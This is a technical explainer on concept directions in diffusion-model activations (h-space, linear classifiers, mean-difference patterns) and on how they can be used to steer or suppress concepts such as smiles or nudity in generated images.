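# Linear concept directions in diffusion models and their use to suppress concepts in generated images

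## How diffusion models make images and where their internal features sit

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems work this way. At every step, each layer of the network outputs a long list of numbers, called activations or features, that carry information about what the finished image will show. Researchers can often find a vector in the space of these activations, called a concept direction, that represents a concept such as "smile" or "nudity". Shifting the activations along this vector strengthens the concept in the image, and shifting them the opposite way weakens or removes it.

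Companies that release image models want to prevent them from generating nudity, violence or imitations of living artists. Shifting a model's activations might do this without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. But a classifier may detect a concept in the activations that the model doesn't use to build the image, and a shift may fail to remove a concept that the model does use. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of how the model makes an image and where in the network the activations are.

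### From noise to image

Training begins with ordinary images and spoils them. To a clean image $x_0$ the training procedure adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (independent random numbers from a bell curve, one for each number in the image), in a proportion that depends on the timestep $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to close to 0 at the last timestep, $T$, where almost only noise remains. When $\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, the image is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. The influential denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 used 1,000 timesteps. The denoising network, $\epsilon_\theta$, takes the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

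Generation runs backwards, from $t=T$ to $t=0$, so high timesteps belong to the beginning of the process. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one step as a sum of three terms:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t + \sigma_t z_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

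$P_t$ is the predicted clean image, which is the noisy image minus the predicted noise, rescaled. $D_t$, the direction pointing back to the noisy image, adds back most of the predicted noise, so the step produces a slightly less noisy image. Early predictions of the clean image are vague, and the procedure moves only slightly towards each one before the network makes a new one. The last term, $\sigma_t z_t$, is fresh random noise.

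When $\sigma_t = 0$, sampling adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise $x_T$ fully determines the image. Song and colleagues named this deterministic version the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM). A particular larger value of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM, in which two runs from the same starting noise produce different images. Both use the same trained network, and papers often specify the choice with a number $\eta$, which is 0 for DDIM and 1 for DDPM. DDIM can skip most of the timesteps and still produce good images, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster. It can also run in reverse to compute the starting noise for a real photograph, then regenerate the photograph almost perfectly from that noise. Because DDIM is deterministic, researchers studying concept directions can generate an image from the same starting noise with and without a shift in the activations and attribute any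 difference to the shift.

The content of the image appears gradually. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, computed which changes to the noisy image most affect the network's deepest layer. These changes involved broad shapes (low frequencies) early in generation and fine detail later. The text prompt also influenced them less as generation went on. The same shift can therefore have effects early in the process that it cannot have near the end.

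### The denoising network

Most research on concept directions in diffusion models has used one type of denoising network, the U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, give the dimensions of a U-Net that produces 256 × 256 images. Its first layers output a grid of 256 × 256 positions with 128 numbers, or channels, at each position. Downsampling blocks then halve the side of the grid at each step, to 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8, while the number of channels grows to 512. The smallest grid, called the bottleneck, holds 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers, compared with 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 for the colour image. Upsampling blocks bring the grid back to full size, and the final layer outputs the predicted noise.

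The bottleneck's grid is too small to hold fine detail such as individual strands of hair. Skip connections compensate by copying feature maps from the shrinking half of the network directly to layers of the same resolution in the enlarging half. Fine detail can therefore reach the output without passing through the bottleneck, so editing the bottleneck alone may not change it.

In text-to-image models the prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder, usually the one from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of suppression methods, give the operation as

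$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, one for each position in the grid, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text. The product of a query and a key measures how relevant a token is to a position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps these scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", the positions where the dog appears can draw mainly on the token "dog". The U-Net has cross-attention layers at many depths, and it is possible to intervene there as well as at the bottleneck.

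Newer systems such as Flux replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Two text encoders process the prompt, and its tokens then pass through the same transformer layers as the image tokens. Xie and colleagues describe this architecture as "attention-free", which is misleading because transformer layers use attention. Flux lacks only the separate cross-attention step, since text and image tokens attend to one another in a single sequence. Flux also learns by flow matching, in which the network predicts the velocity that carries noise towards an image. The main difference for concept directions is that the grid of image tokens never shrinks. A diffusion transformer therefore has no bottleneck like the U-Net's, and anyone looking for a direction has to choose among many layers of equal size.

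### Three meanings of "latent space"

Papers on diffusion models use "latent space" for three different things. The oldest meaning is the space of noisy images, $x_t$. Editing in this space works poorly. Kwon and colleagues note that adjusting the starting noise to fit a text description distorts the image or changes the wrong thing. Park and colleagues did find usable directions in this space, but they did so by identifying the changes to $x_t$ that change the bottleneck activations most.

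"Latent space" also refers to the compressed image space of Stable Diffusion. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses each image into a smaller grid. The early versions reduce a 512 × 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) to a 64 × 64 × 4 grid (16,384 numbers). All the noising and denoising takes place on this grid, so the "noisy image" in such latent diffusion models is a noisy compressed image. A decoder turns the final result into pixels.

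Finally, "latent space" can mean the activations of the denoising network. The network computes these from $x_t$ at every timestep, whereas the starting noise is an input drawn at random. Most concept directions used for steering and suppression are directions in activation space, and the best-studied activations are those of the U-Net's bottleneck.

### h-space

Kwon and colleagues were looking for a place in a frozen, already trained model where a shift would change one attribute of an image and leave the rest alone. The simplest idea is to add a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the predicted noise. But the predicted noise enters each step twice with opposite signs, once subtracted inside $P_t$ and once added in $D_t$, and the two effects nearly cancel. What remains in a DDIM step is

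$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

where $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise that separates one timestep from the next. With $\beta_t = 0.001$ and $\alpha_t = 0.5$ the factor is about −0.0007. Their remedy, the asymmetric reverse process or Asyrp, puts the shifted prediction into $P_t$ and leaves the original one in $D_t$, so that the cancellation does not occur.

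However, the derivation does not prove that a shift in both terms has little effect on the final image. The unshifted noise prediction acts on the image through the same small factor, and over a thousand steps it turns noise into a face. A shift that keeps pointing the same way can add up too. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, put the shift into both terms and still obtained the edits they wanted. In their comparison, Asyrp made the effect stronger, but a larger shift without it gave very similar pictures. Leaving out Asyrp also saved computation, because Asyrp needs two passes through the network at each step instead of one.

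The choice of where to apply the shift mattered more for later work. When Kwon and colleagues fitted a shift in the predicted noise to one picture, it distorted other pictures, so they shifted the bottleneck activations, $h_t$, instead. They named the space of these activations h-space. They also tried the other layers of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts just before and after the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and shifts in later layers produced severe artefacts. The bottleneck has the smallest grid, and no skip connection feeds into it.

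They found the shift $\Delta h_t$ for an attribute by training a small network to output it, without labelled examples or a classifier, although a classifier can supply a vector of the same kind. Training pushed the change in the image's CLIP embedding to be parallel to the change between the embeddings of two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face", and a penalty kept the rest of the picture close to the original. This took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards with 1,000 images per attribute. At generation they applied the shift only in the early part of the process, from timestep 1,000 to 513 for a smile and from 1,000 to 321 for a more drastic change, such as turning a photo into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait. They then ran plain DDIM steps, and added some fresh noise in the last 167 timesteps to sharpen the result. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses the same three phases.

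Kwon and colleagues reported that h-space has several convenient properties:

- The same shift has the same effect on different images. A shift fitted to one face made other faces smile, and the average of the shifts for 20 images worked almost as well as individual ones.
- The size of the shift sets the strength of the change. Negative multiples reversed it, although the training had included only positive ones.
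- Shifts add up. The sum of "young" and "sad" gave a face that was both.
- Image quality survives. A random shift as large as the one for smiling left a realistic picture, while a comparable random shift in the predicted noise ruined it.
- The shift is much the same at every timestep. A single vector, averaged over images and timesteps, did nearly the same job, with slight differences in details such as hair.

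The most interesting property for suppression is that a negative multiple reverses the edit, which suggests that a direction for adding a concept can also remove it. But the evidence for all five properties consists largely of example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. On familiar facial attributes, participants preferred Asyrp overall in about 95% of comparisons. This is evidence of the quality of the edits, but it doesn't establish any single property of the space.

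Later experiments have qualified some of the list. Haas and colleagues found that small shifts in random h-space directions change the picture little, but larger ones quickly degrade it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a system to discover directions without text or labels. The system learned shifts that pushed every sample into the same meaningless pattern until they added a network that penalised unrealistic images.

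The variety of the training images also matters. Most of the clean results come from models trained on centred, aligned faces. Kwon and colleagues could still edit images with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects, but images of one class did not share one region of h-space. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations, so they had to gather similar images before they could fit a shift. Park and colleagues found that the local structure of the bottleneck stays similar across timesteps for faces and flowers but not for ImageNet. The clean results may therefore not carry over to text-to-image models, which are trained on pictures of nearly everything and are the models from which people most want to remove concepts.

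Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to future research, and others have since studied h-space there. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, recorded the middle-layer activations of a text-to-image latent diffusion model for various prompts and found them noisy across timesteps and random seeds. They compared only runs with the same seed to isolate the effect of a prompt, and they suggest averaging the differences over several seeds. A fitted shift may therefore work at all timesteps even though the raw activations vary considerably. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), however, found that paintings by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model at each of four noise levels. These clusters show that the artist can be identified from the activations, but not that the model uses this information to generate images.

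### What the bottleneck leaves out

A more direct test is to swap the bottleneck activations of two images. Haas and colleagues generated two faces and recorded the activations $h_t$ of each at every timestep. They then regenerated each face with the same starting noise and added noise, but with the other face's bottleneck activations. This swapped high-level content such as gender between the images but left the backgrounds unchanged.

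Because everything else stayed fixed, the exchange shows that the bottleneck determines the main content of the picture, but also that h-space is, in their words, "not a complete latent representation". The rest of the image depends on the noise, which also reaches the output through the skip connections. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) use this division in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, combining the bottleneck features of two images to carry the content of one into the other.

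However, the swap replaces all 32,768 numbers at every timestep, so it doesn't show which direction among them encodes gender and which encodes age. It also doesn't prove that a given concept is encoded only in the bottleneck. If the skip connections carry part of what makes an image count as nudity or as a Van Gogh, a shift in h-space may weaken the concept without removing it.

### How experiments measure suppression

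Tests of suppression must check that the unwanted concept is gone and that other images are still good. Xie and colleagues list the usual tools, four of which recur throughout the literature. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a collection of real users' prompts for testing whether a model produces nudity, violence and other inappropriate content. NudeNet detects exposed body parts in images, so researchers can count how many remain after suppression. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt by comparing their CLIP embeddings, and higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to extract features from generated and real images, then compares the statistics of the two sets, and lower is better.

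## From a linear classifier to a concept direction

Given labelled images with and without the concept, a linear classifier can provide a direction in h-space in about a second, compared with about 20 minutes for the networks that Kwon and colleagues trained. Researchers used this method on image classifiers and other image generators before applying it to diffusion models. The main difficulty is that the vector that best separates two groups of activations often doesn't point in the direction in which the groups differ.

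### The procedure

The procedure starts with two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. The labels can come from an annotated collection, an automatic detector or the prompts that produced the images. Ideally the two sets differ in nothing else, because the classifier will pick up any difference between them. If all the smiling faces are women and all the serious ones are men, the classifier cannot separate smiling from gender.

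The next step is to record the diffusion model's activations for each image. If the model generated the image, one can record them during generation. A photograph first needs DDIM inversion, which produces noisy versions of it. The model can denoise these back into the photograph, so the photograph's label applies to them too.

Every layer and timestep has its own activations, and so its own direction. In image classifiers, early layers represent simple concepts such as colours and edges, and later layers represent more abstract ones (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, *Navigating Neural Space*, 2022). In diffusion models, the bottleneck isn't always the best layer to use. *ESSI* (2026) studies concepts in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many features, with only a few active at once. In its preliminary experiments with the text-to-image model SDXL-Turbo, the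 last downsampling block before the bottleneck gave better features than the other blocks.

A U-Net layer outputs a grid, but a linear classifier needs a single vector. Flattening the grid keeps all 32,768 numbers at the bottleneck, while averaging over positions leaves one per channel, or 512. Flattening preserves location, which helps with aligned faces because the mouth is always in the same place. Averaging discards location, so it suits concepts that can appear anywhere, but the resulting direction has to be added equally at every position.

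A linear classifier computes a score from the activation vector $a$:

$$f(a) = w^{\top}a + b$$

The entries of $w$ are the weights, and $b$ sets the threshold. The classifier predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space. For any two points $a$ and $a'$ on it, $w^{\top}(a-a')=0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the concept direction, the unit normal vector $u = w/\lVert w\rVert$, which points towards the side where the classifier predicts the concept. A step along $u$ raises the score more than any other step of the same length.

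### Three ways to compute the vector

Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$ and let $t_i$ be $+1$ if the image has the concept and $-1$ if it doesn't. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$P(t=+1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}a+b)}}$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-t_i(w^{\top}a_i+b)}\right)$$

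Every image affects the result, although images far out on the correct side have little influence.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) minimises a different sum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-t_i(w^{\top}a_i+b)\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

An image adds nothing to the first term once it is on the correct side of the boundary and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. The images close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, therefore determine where the boundary lies. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. When a hyperplane can separate the two sets perfectly and the penalty is very weak, the SVM finds the separating hyperplane with the widest empty margin on either side.

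The mean-difference direction needs no fitting at all:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the average activation vector of the images with the concept, and $\mu_-$ the average of those without it.

The three vectors are related through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose that the activations in both classes follow a Gaussian distribution with different means but the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is then

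$$(\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a + \text{constant}$$

This is a linear score, and no classifier can do better. Its weight vector is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

This classifier is linear discriminant analysis. With enough data, logistic regression gives the same direction. An SVM has a different loss, but the spread of the data affects its boundary in a similar way.

The best weight vector is therefore the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance. If all the activations vary equally and independently, this multiplication changes only the vector's length, so the two directions are the same. Otherwise, it turns the vector away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. A penalty on large weights partly undoes this turn. In ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with such a penalty, the weights become $(\Sigma+\lambda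 I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, their direction approaches that of the mean difference. With 100 images and 32,768 activations, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the result depends on the penalty as well as the data.

### Concept activation vectors and GAN boundaries

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) named these vectors concept activation vectors (CAVs). For a network that classifies images, it defined a CAV as the normal to a hyperplane separating examples of a concept from random images. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes. In some experiments, an analyst collected just 30 pictures with a search engine.

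They used the vectors to measure whether a concept affects a prediction, in a procedure called testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let $h_k(a)$ be the network's score for class $k$, such as "zebra", as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of the class to a concept with unit vector $u$ is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h_k(a)\cdot u$$

$S$ is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. A score near 0.5 means there is no consistent effect.

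Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. They also sorted pictures by their similarity to a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to the CAV for "CEO" showed pinstripes, so the vector had evidently encoded suits and ties as well as the intended concept.

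Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used CAVs to stop image classifiers from relying on an irrelevant feature that happened to go with one class in the training pictures. They represented the feature with a CAV, then either inserted a layer that suppressed its signal or trained the network further to remove its reliance on the feature.

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) applied the same geometry to image generation with a method called InterFaceGAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image in a single pass. Shen and colleagues assume that a hyperplane separates the codes of faces with and without an attribute, such as a smile, and that the strength of the attribute is proportional to the signed distance $u^{\top}z$ from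 this hyperplane. To edit a face, they replace $z$ with $z+\alpha u$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the attribute and a negative one weakens it.

They fitted linear SVMs for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. On 6,000 faces with clear-cut attributes, the boundaries were 95.6% to 100% accurate. On 480,000 random faces, many of them presumably ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Even so, edits along the normal vectors changed all five attributes smoothly in both directions. They also labelled 4,000 flawed pictures and found a direction that repaired some of the flaws, so the approach worked for something less obvious than a facial attribute.

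When a large step moved the code to a distance of more than about 5 from the boundary, the edited face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random codes with 512 entries lie that far out, so a large step takes the code into a region from which the generator almost never receives inputs.

### BoundaryDiffusion

A GAN has one latent code per image, while a diffusion model has a noisy image and a set of activations at every timestep. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted the SVM approach to diffusion models in *Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models*. Their method, BoundaryDiffusion, makes a single edit at one timestep and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

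To choose the timestep, Zhu and colleagues track the length of the noisy image, treated as a vector. Pure noise with $d$ entries has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, or 443 for a 256 × 256 colour image. The length hardly changes early in generation and then falls as the picture takes shape. They look for the first drop of about 4 within 100 timesteps, which they place near timestep 500. This rule is only a rough guide. In their 256 × 256 face model, the length fell by 2.3 between timesteps 700 and 600 and by 7.6 between 600 and 500, so timestep 600 would fit the rule about as well. But earlier work on editing had also used values around 500, chosen by inspecting the resulting images.

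The method has four steps:

1. Take about 100 labelled photographs and invert them to timestep 500 with DDIM.
2. Fit one linear SVM to the noisy images and another to the h-space activations. This takes about a second on one graphics card.
3. Invert the photograph to be edited to the same timestep, then shift its noisy image and its bottleneck activations along the two normal vectors.
4. Generate the rest of the image, adding fresh random noise as in DDPM.

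For faces, they used CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. For concepts without labels, such as a church with a red brick wall, they generated example images with Stable Diffusion. The instructions for their code, *BoundaryDiffusion*, advise adjusting the number of images to the attribute and judging the boundary by its accuracy on test images.

The fresh noise in the last step reduces distortion that can follow inversion. Inverted photographs had shorter noise vectors than randomly drawn noise (95 against 111 in a 64 × 64 model), and small changes to these vectors often produced distorted pictures under deterministic sampling. The fresh noise also changes the picture, so some differences between the original and the edited photograph may not come from the shift.

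The formula for the edit in the main text of the paper contains an error. With the symbols used here, it is

$$x' = x + \zeta\, d(u,x), \qquad d(u,x)=u^{\top}x$$

where $\zeta$ sets the strength. Since $d(u,x)$ is a single number, this would add the same amount to every entry of the noisy image, whatever the concept. The algorithm in the appendix includes the missing normal vectors:

$$x' = x + d_x u_x, \qquad h' = h + d_h u_h$$

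Here $u_x$ and $u_h$ are the normal vectors for the noisy image and h-space, and $d_x$ and $d_h$ are distances the user chooses. Zhu and colleagues showed results for distances from −150 to 150, and a shift of 150 is about a third of the length of the noisy image at timestep 500. The algorithm also computes $d_x-u_x^{\top}x$, the shift that would place every image at the same distance $d_x$ from the boundary, but its last step adds $d_x$ itself. As a result, a broad grin and a faint smile receive the same correction, whereas the computed shift would correct the grin more.

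The main test was adding and removing smiles in CelebA-HQ portraits. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with Asyrp and DiffusionCLIP, which they estimate take about 30 minutes of training per attribute. They computed FID on 500 test photographs. They also had 20 people choose the best of the three edits, once for image quality and once for the smile.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Change matches the text | Layout preserved | Chosen for quality | Chosen for the smile |
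|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryDiffusion | 63.14 | 0.17 | 90.4% | 55.5% | 46.9% |
| Asyrp | 68.38 | 0.19 | 87.9% | 41.3% | 44.9% |
| DiffusionCLIP | 86.23 | 0.17 | 93.7% | 3.2% | 8.2% |

The "change matches the text" column gives directional CLIP similarity, which compares the change in the image with the change between two descriptions. The "layout preserved" column measures how closely the outlines of facial regions match before and after the edit.

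These results show that a normal vector from 100 images can compete with methods that need far more computation, but not that it makes better smiles. Raters clearly preferred its image quality to Asyrp's, but preferred its smiles by only two percentage points, and Asyrp scored slightly higher on matching the text. FID also favours small edits, since a photograph that hardly changes still looks real. The evidence on suppression is also incomplete, because the FID figures average over adding and removing smiles, and no measure counts how many faces still smile after removal.

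BoundaryDiffusion also doesn't test h-space alone, because it shifts the noisy image too. In an example with one portrait, a shift of the same distance had the strongest effect when applied in both spaces, and a single edit in h-space alone had a weaker effect than one in the noisy image alone. The h-space edit was weaker even though the classifier recognised smiles more accurately in h-space (98%) than in the noisy image (86%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that h-space may need shifts at several timesteps, as Asyrp does.

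### A two-feature example

A classifier's vector can recognise a concept perfectly and still point away from the change that the concept makes. Two features are enough to show this. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings, where one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In terms of activations,

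$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and $n$ is noise that has nothing to do with the concept. The second feature contains no information about the concept, but it reveals the noise in the first. Subtracting it gives $a_1-a_2=s$, a perfect reading. The weights of the perfect classifier are therefore $(1,-1)$.

The average activations are $(1,0)$ with the concept and $(-1,0)$ without it, because the noise averages to zero. The mean difference is $(2,0)$, which points along $(1,0)$. The angle between $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ is 45 degrees, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

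The covariance formula connects the two. Assume that both labels are equally common and that the noise has variance 1. Within each class the two features vary in exactly the same way, so the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse. The covariance of all the samples together does have one, and it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

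which points along $(1,-1)$. As a classifier the mean difference is much worse. It reads only $a_1=s+n$, and with Gaussian noise of variance 1 it gets about 16% of cases wrong.

The angle depends on the noise. If each feature also has independent noise as strong as the shared noise, subtraction can no longer cancel all the noise, and the best weights become $(1,-\tfrac{1}{2})$, about 27 degrees from the mean difference. The angle can also exceed 45 degrees. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages again differ only in the first feature, but the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, 63 degrees from the mean difference. It gives twice as much weight to the feature that contains no information about the class.

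### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a filter and the mean difference a pattern. A filter gives the weights for a sum of the activations that indicates whether the concept is present. A pattern describes how the activations differ when the concept is present. In the two-feature example, the pattern $(1,0)$ correctly shows that the concept appears only in the first feature. Someone who mistook the filter $(1,-1)$ for a pattern would conclude that the concept lowers the second feature.

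Any filter can be converted into a pattern. Up to its length, the pattern is

$$p = \Sigma_a w$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of all the activations. There is no need to compute the whole matrix, since each entry of $p$ is the covariance between one activation and the classifier's score. In the example, the score is $s$, which has covariance 1 with the first feature and 0 with the second, so the result is $(1,0)$. For linear discriminant analysis the conversion gives exactly the mean difference. For an SVM or a classifier with a penalty, the match is only approximate.

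Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, an unrelated distractor 60% and noise the rest. The patterns recovered the true layout of the signal well. In most filters, the distractor caused an extra patch of large weights, and the filters varied much more than the patterns between data sets. Forcing most of the weights to zero did not help, because a filter with few non-zero weights can still extract a signal that is present in many sensors. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applies the same reasoning to artificial networks and concludes that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

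Pahde and colleagues applied the argument to CAVs and proposed using the pattern in place of the classifier's normal vector. They point out that filters also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, its entry in the mean difference grows by the same factor, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the activations before fitting helps, but researchers often skip this step.

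The test on real networks used pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without an added timestamp, and took the change in activations as the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and on three collections of images, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the SVM's normal vector was, although the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. This definition of the true direction somewhat favours the mean difference, which over such pairs is the average of these changes. Still, the change that a concept causes in the activations is a reasonable target for anyone who wants to steer with the vector.

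They also used the vectors to train networks not to rely on the timestamp. Before this training, 62% of the evidence for a prediction in VGG16 came from the timestamp region. The share fell to between 54% and 60% with the classifiers' vectors, and to 26% with the mean difference. The choice of vector hardly mattered in ResNet18, where the share fell from 30% to 28% or 29% with any of them. These networks classify images, so the size of the benefit could be different in a diffusion model.

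Pahde and colleagues recommend a filter for detecting whether a concept is present and a pattern when the direction itself matters. However, if people with glasses are older on average in the labelled images, the mean difference for glasses will include some of the difference in age, and converting a filter into a pattern does not remove this age component. A classifier can sometimes separate the two attributes if the sample also contains enough young people with glasses and old people without them. BoundaryDiffusion steers with a filter, the SVM's normal vector, and its smile edits show that a filter can be close enough to a useful direction to change an image.

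## Concepts a classifier can read and concepts the model uses

Zhu and colleagues trained a smile classifier that was more accurate in h-space than in the noisy image, but in their example, a shift in h-space changed the portrait less than a shift in the noisy image did. These results can differ because accuracy measures whether a concept is readable, not whether the model uses it. A concept is linearly readable at a given layer and timestep if a linear classifier trained on the activations there can predict whether held-out images contain the concept. The model uses a direction if changing the activations along it produces the corresponding change in the image, such as removing a smile or moving an object to the left.

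Recorded activations are enough to show that a classifier can read a concept, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the activations and looking at the resulting image. Suppression depends on this use, because shifting activations along a direction the model doesn't use leaves the image unchanged.

### Why readability does not imply use

Suppose that two activations indicate the same concept, with $s$ for the concept and $n$ for unrelated noise as in the earlier two-feature example:

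$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = s$$

Suppose also that the later layers build the image from $a_1$ and ignore $a_2$. The best classifier is always right and relies entirely on $a_2$, which has no noise. Its normal vector is $(0,1)$, so a shift along it has no effect on the image. The mean difference, $(2,2)$, works better here because a shift of length 1 along it changes $a_1$ by about 0.71.

Many directions in a real layer's activations have little or no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $R$, shifting them by $d$ doesn't change its output when $Rd=0$, and nonzero shifts like this always exist when $R$ has fewer rows than columns. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear classifiers in language models to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved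 substantially. The unrestricted classifiers had evidently put much of their weight on directions with little influence.

A classifier can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, or information that the model copied from the prompt. Conversely, a model may use a concept that a linear classifier can't read because the model encodes it in a curved or scattered way.

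### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from images without depth measurements, but its pictures usually have a consistent perspective. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth information in its activations and tested whether the model uses it. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing distorted and unsuitable ones. Two existing vision models labelled the finished images, one by outlining the main foreground object and the other by estimating the relative depth of every pixel.

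They trained a separate linear classifier for each step at each of the 16 self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information. Each classifier used the channels at one position to predict whether that position belonged to the foreground. A linear regression predicted depth in the same way. They trained on 246 images and tested on the other 371.

The score for the foreground was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap of two regions $A$ and $B$:

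$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. At the last step, layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net reached an average Dice score of 0.85 and a depth error of 0.47. In a copy of the network with random weights, the best results were 0.30 and 0.95. The trained network's better results therefore came from what it had learned, not just from the large number of activations available to the classifier.

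Most of it appeared within the first five steps, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. The Dice score at step 5 was already 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a similar classifier on the image autoencoder's activations. In one example, a hotel room, the layout was readable at step 5, but the depth-estimation model couldn't recover it from the decoded picture until step 11. Depth could be read more accurately from the best layer of the enlarging half than from the bottleneck, with errors of 0.47 and 0.59 at the last step.

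Chen and colleagues moved each foreground outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then adjusted the activations until the classifier predicted the moved outline, and let the model finish the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. They did this during the first five steps, in the self-attention layers of the enlarging half. Over 1,855 attempts, the median Dice score between the moved outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the moved outlines, because a large object still overlaps its outline after the move. A similar intervention on depth, in all self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

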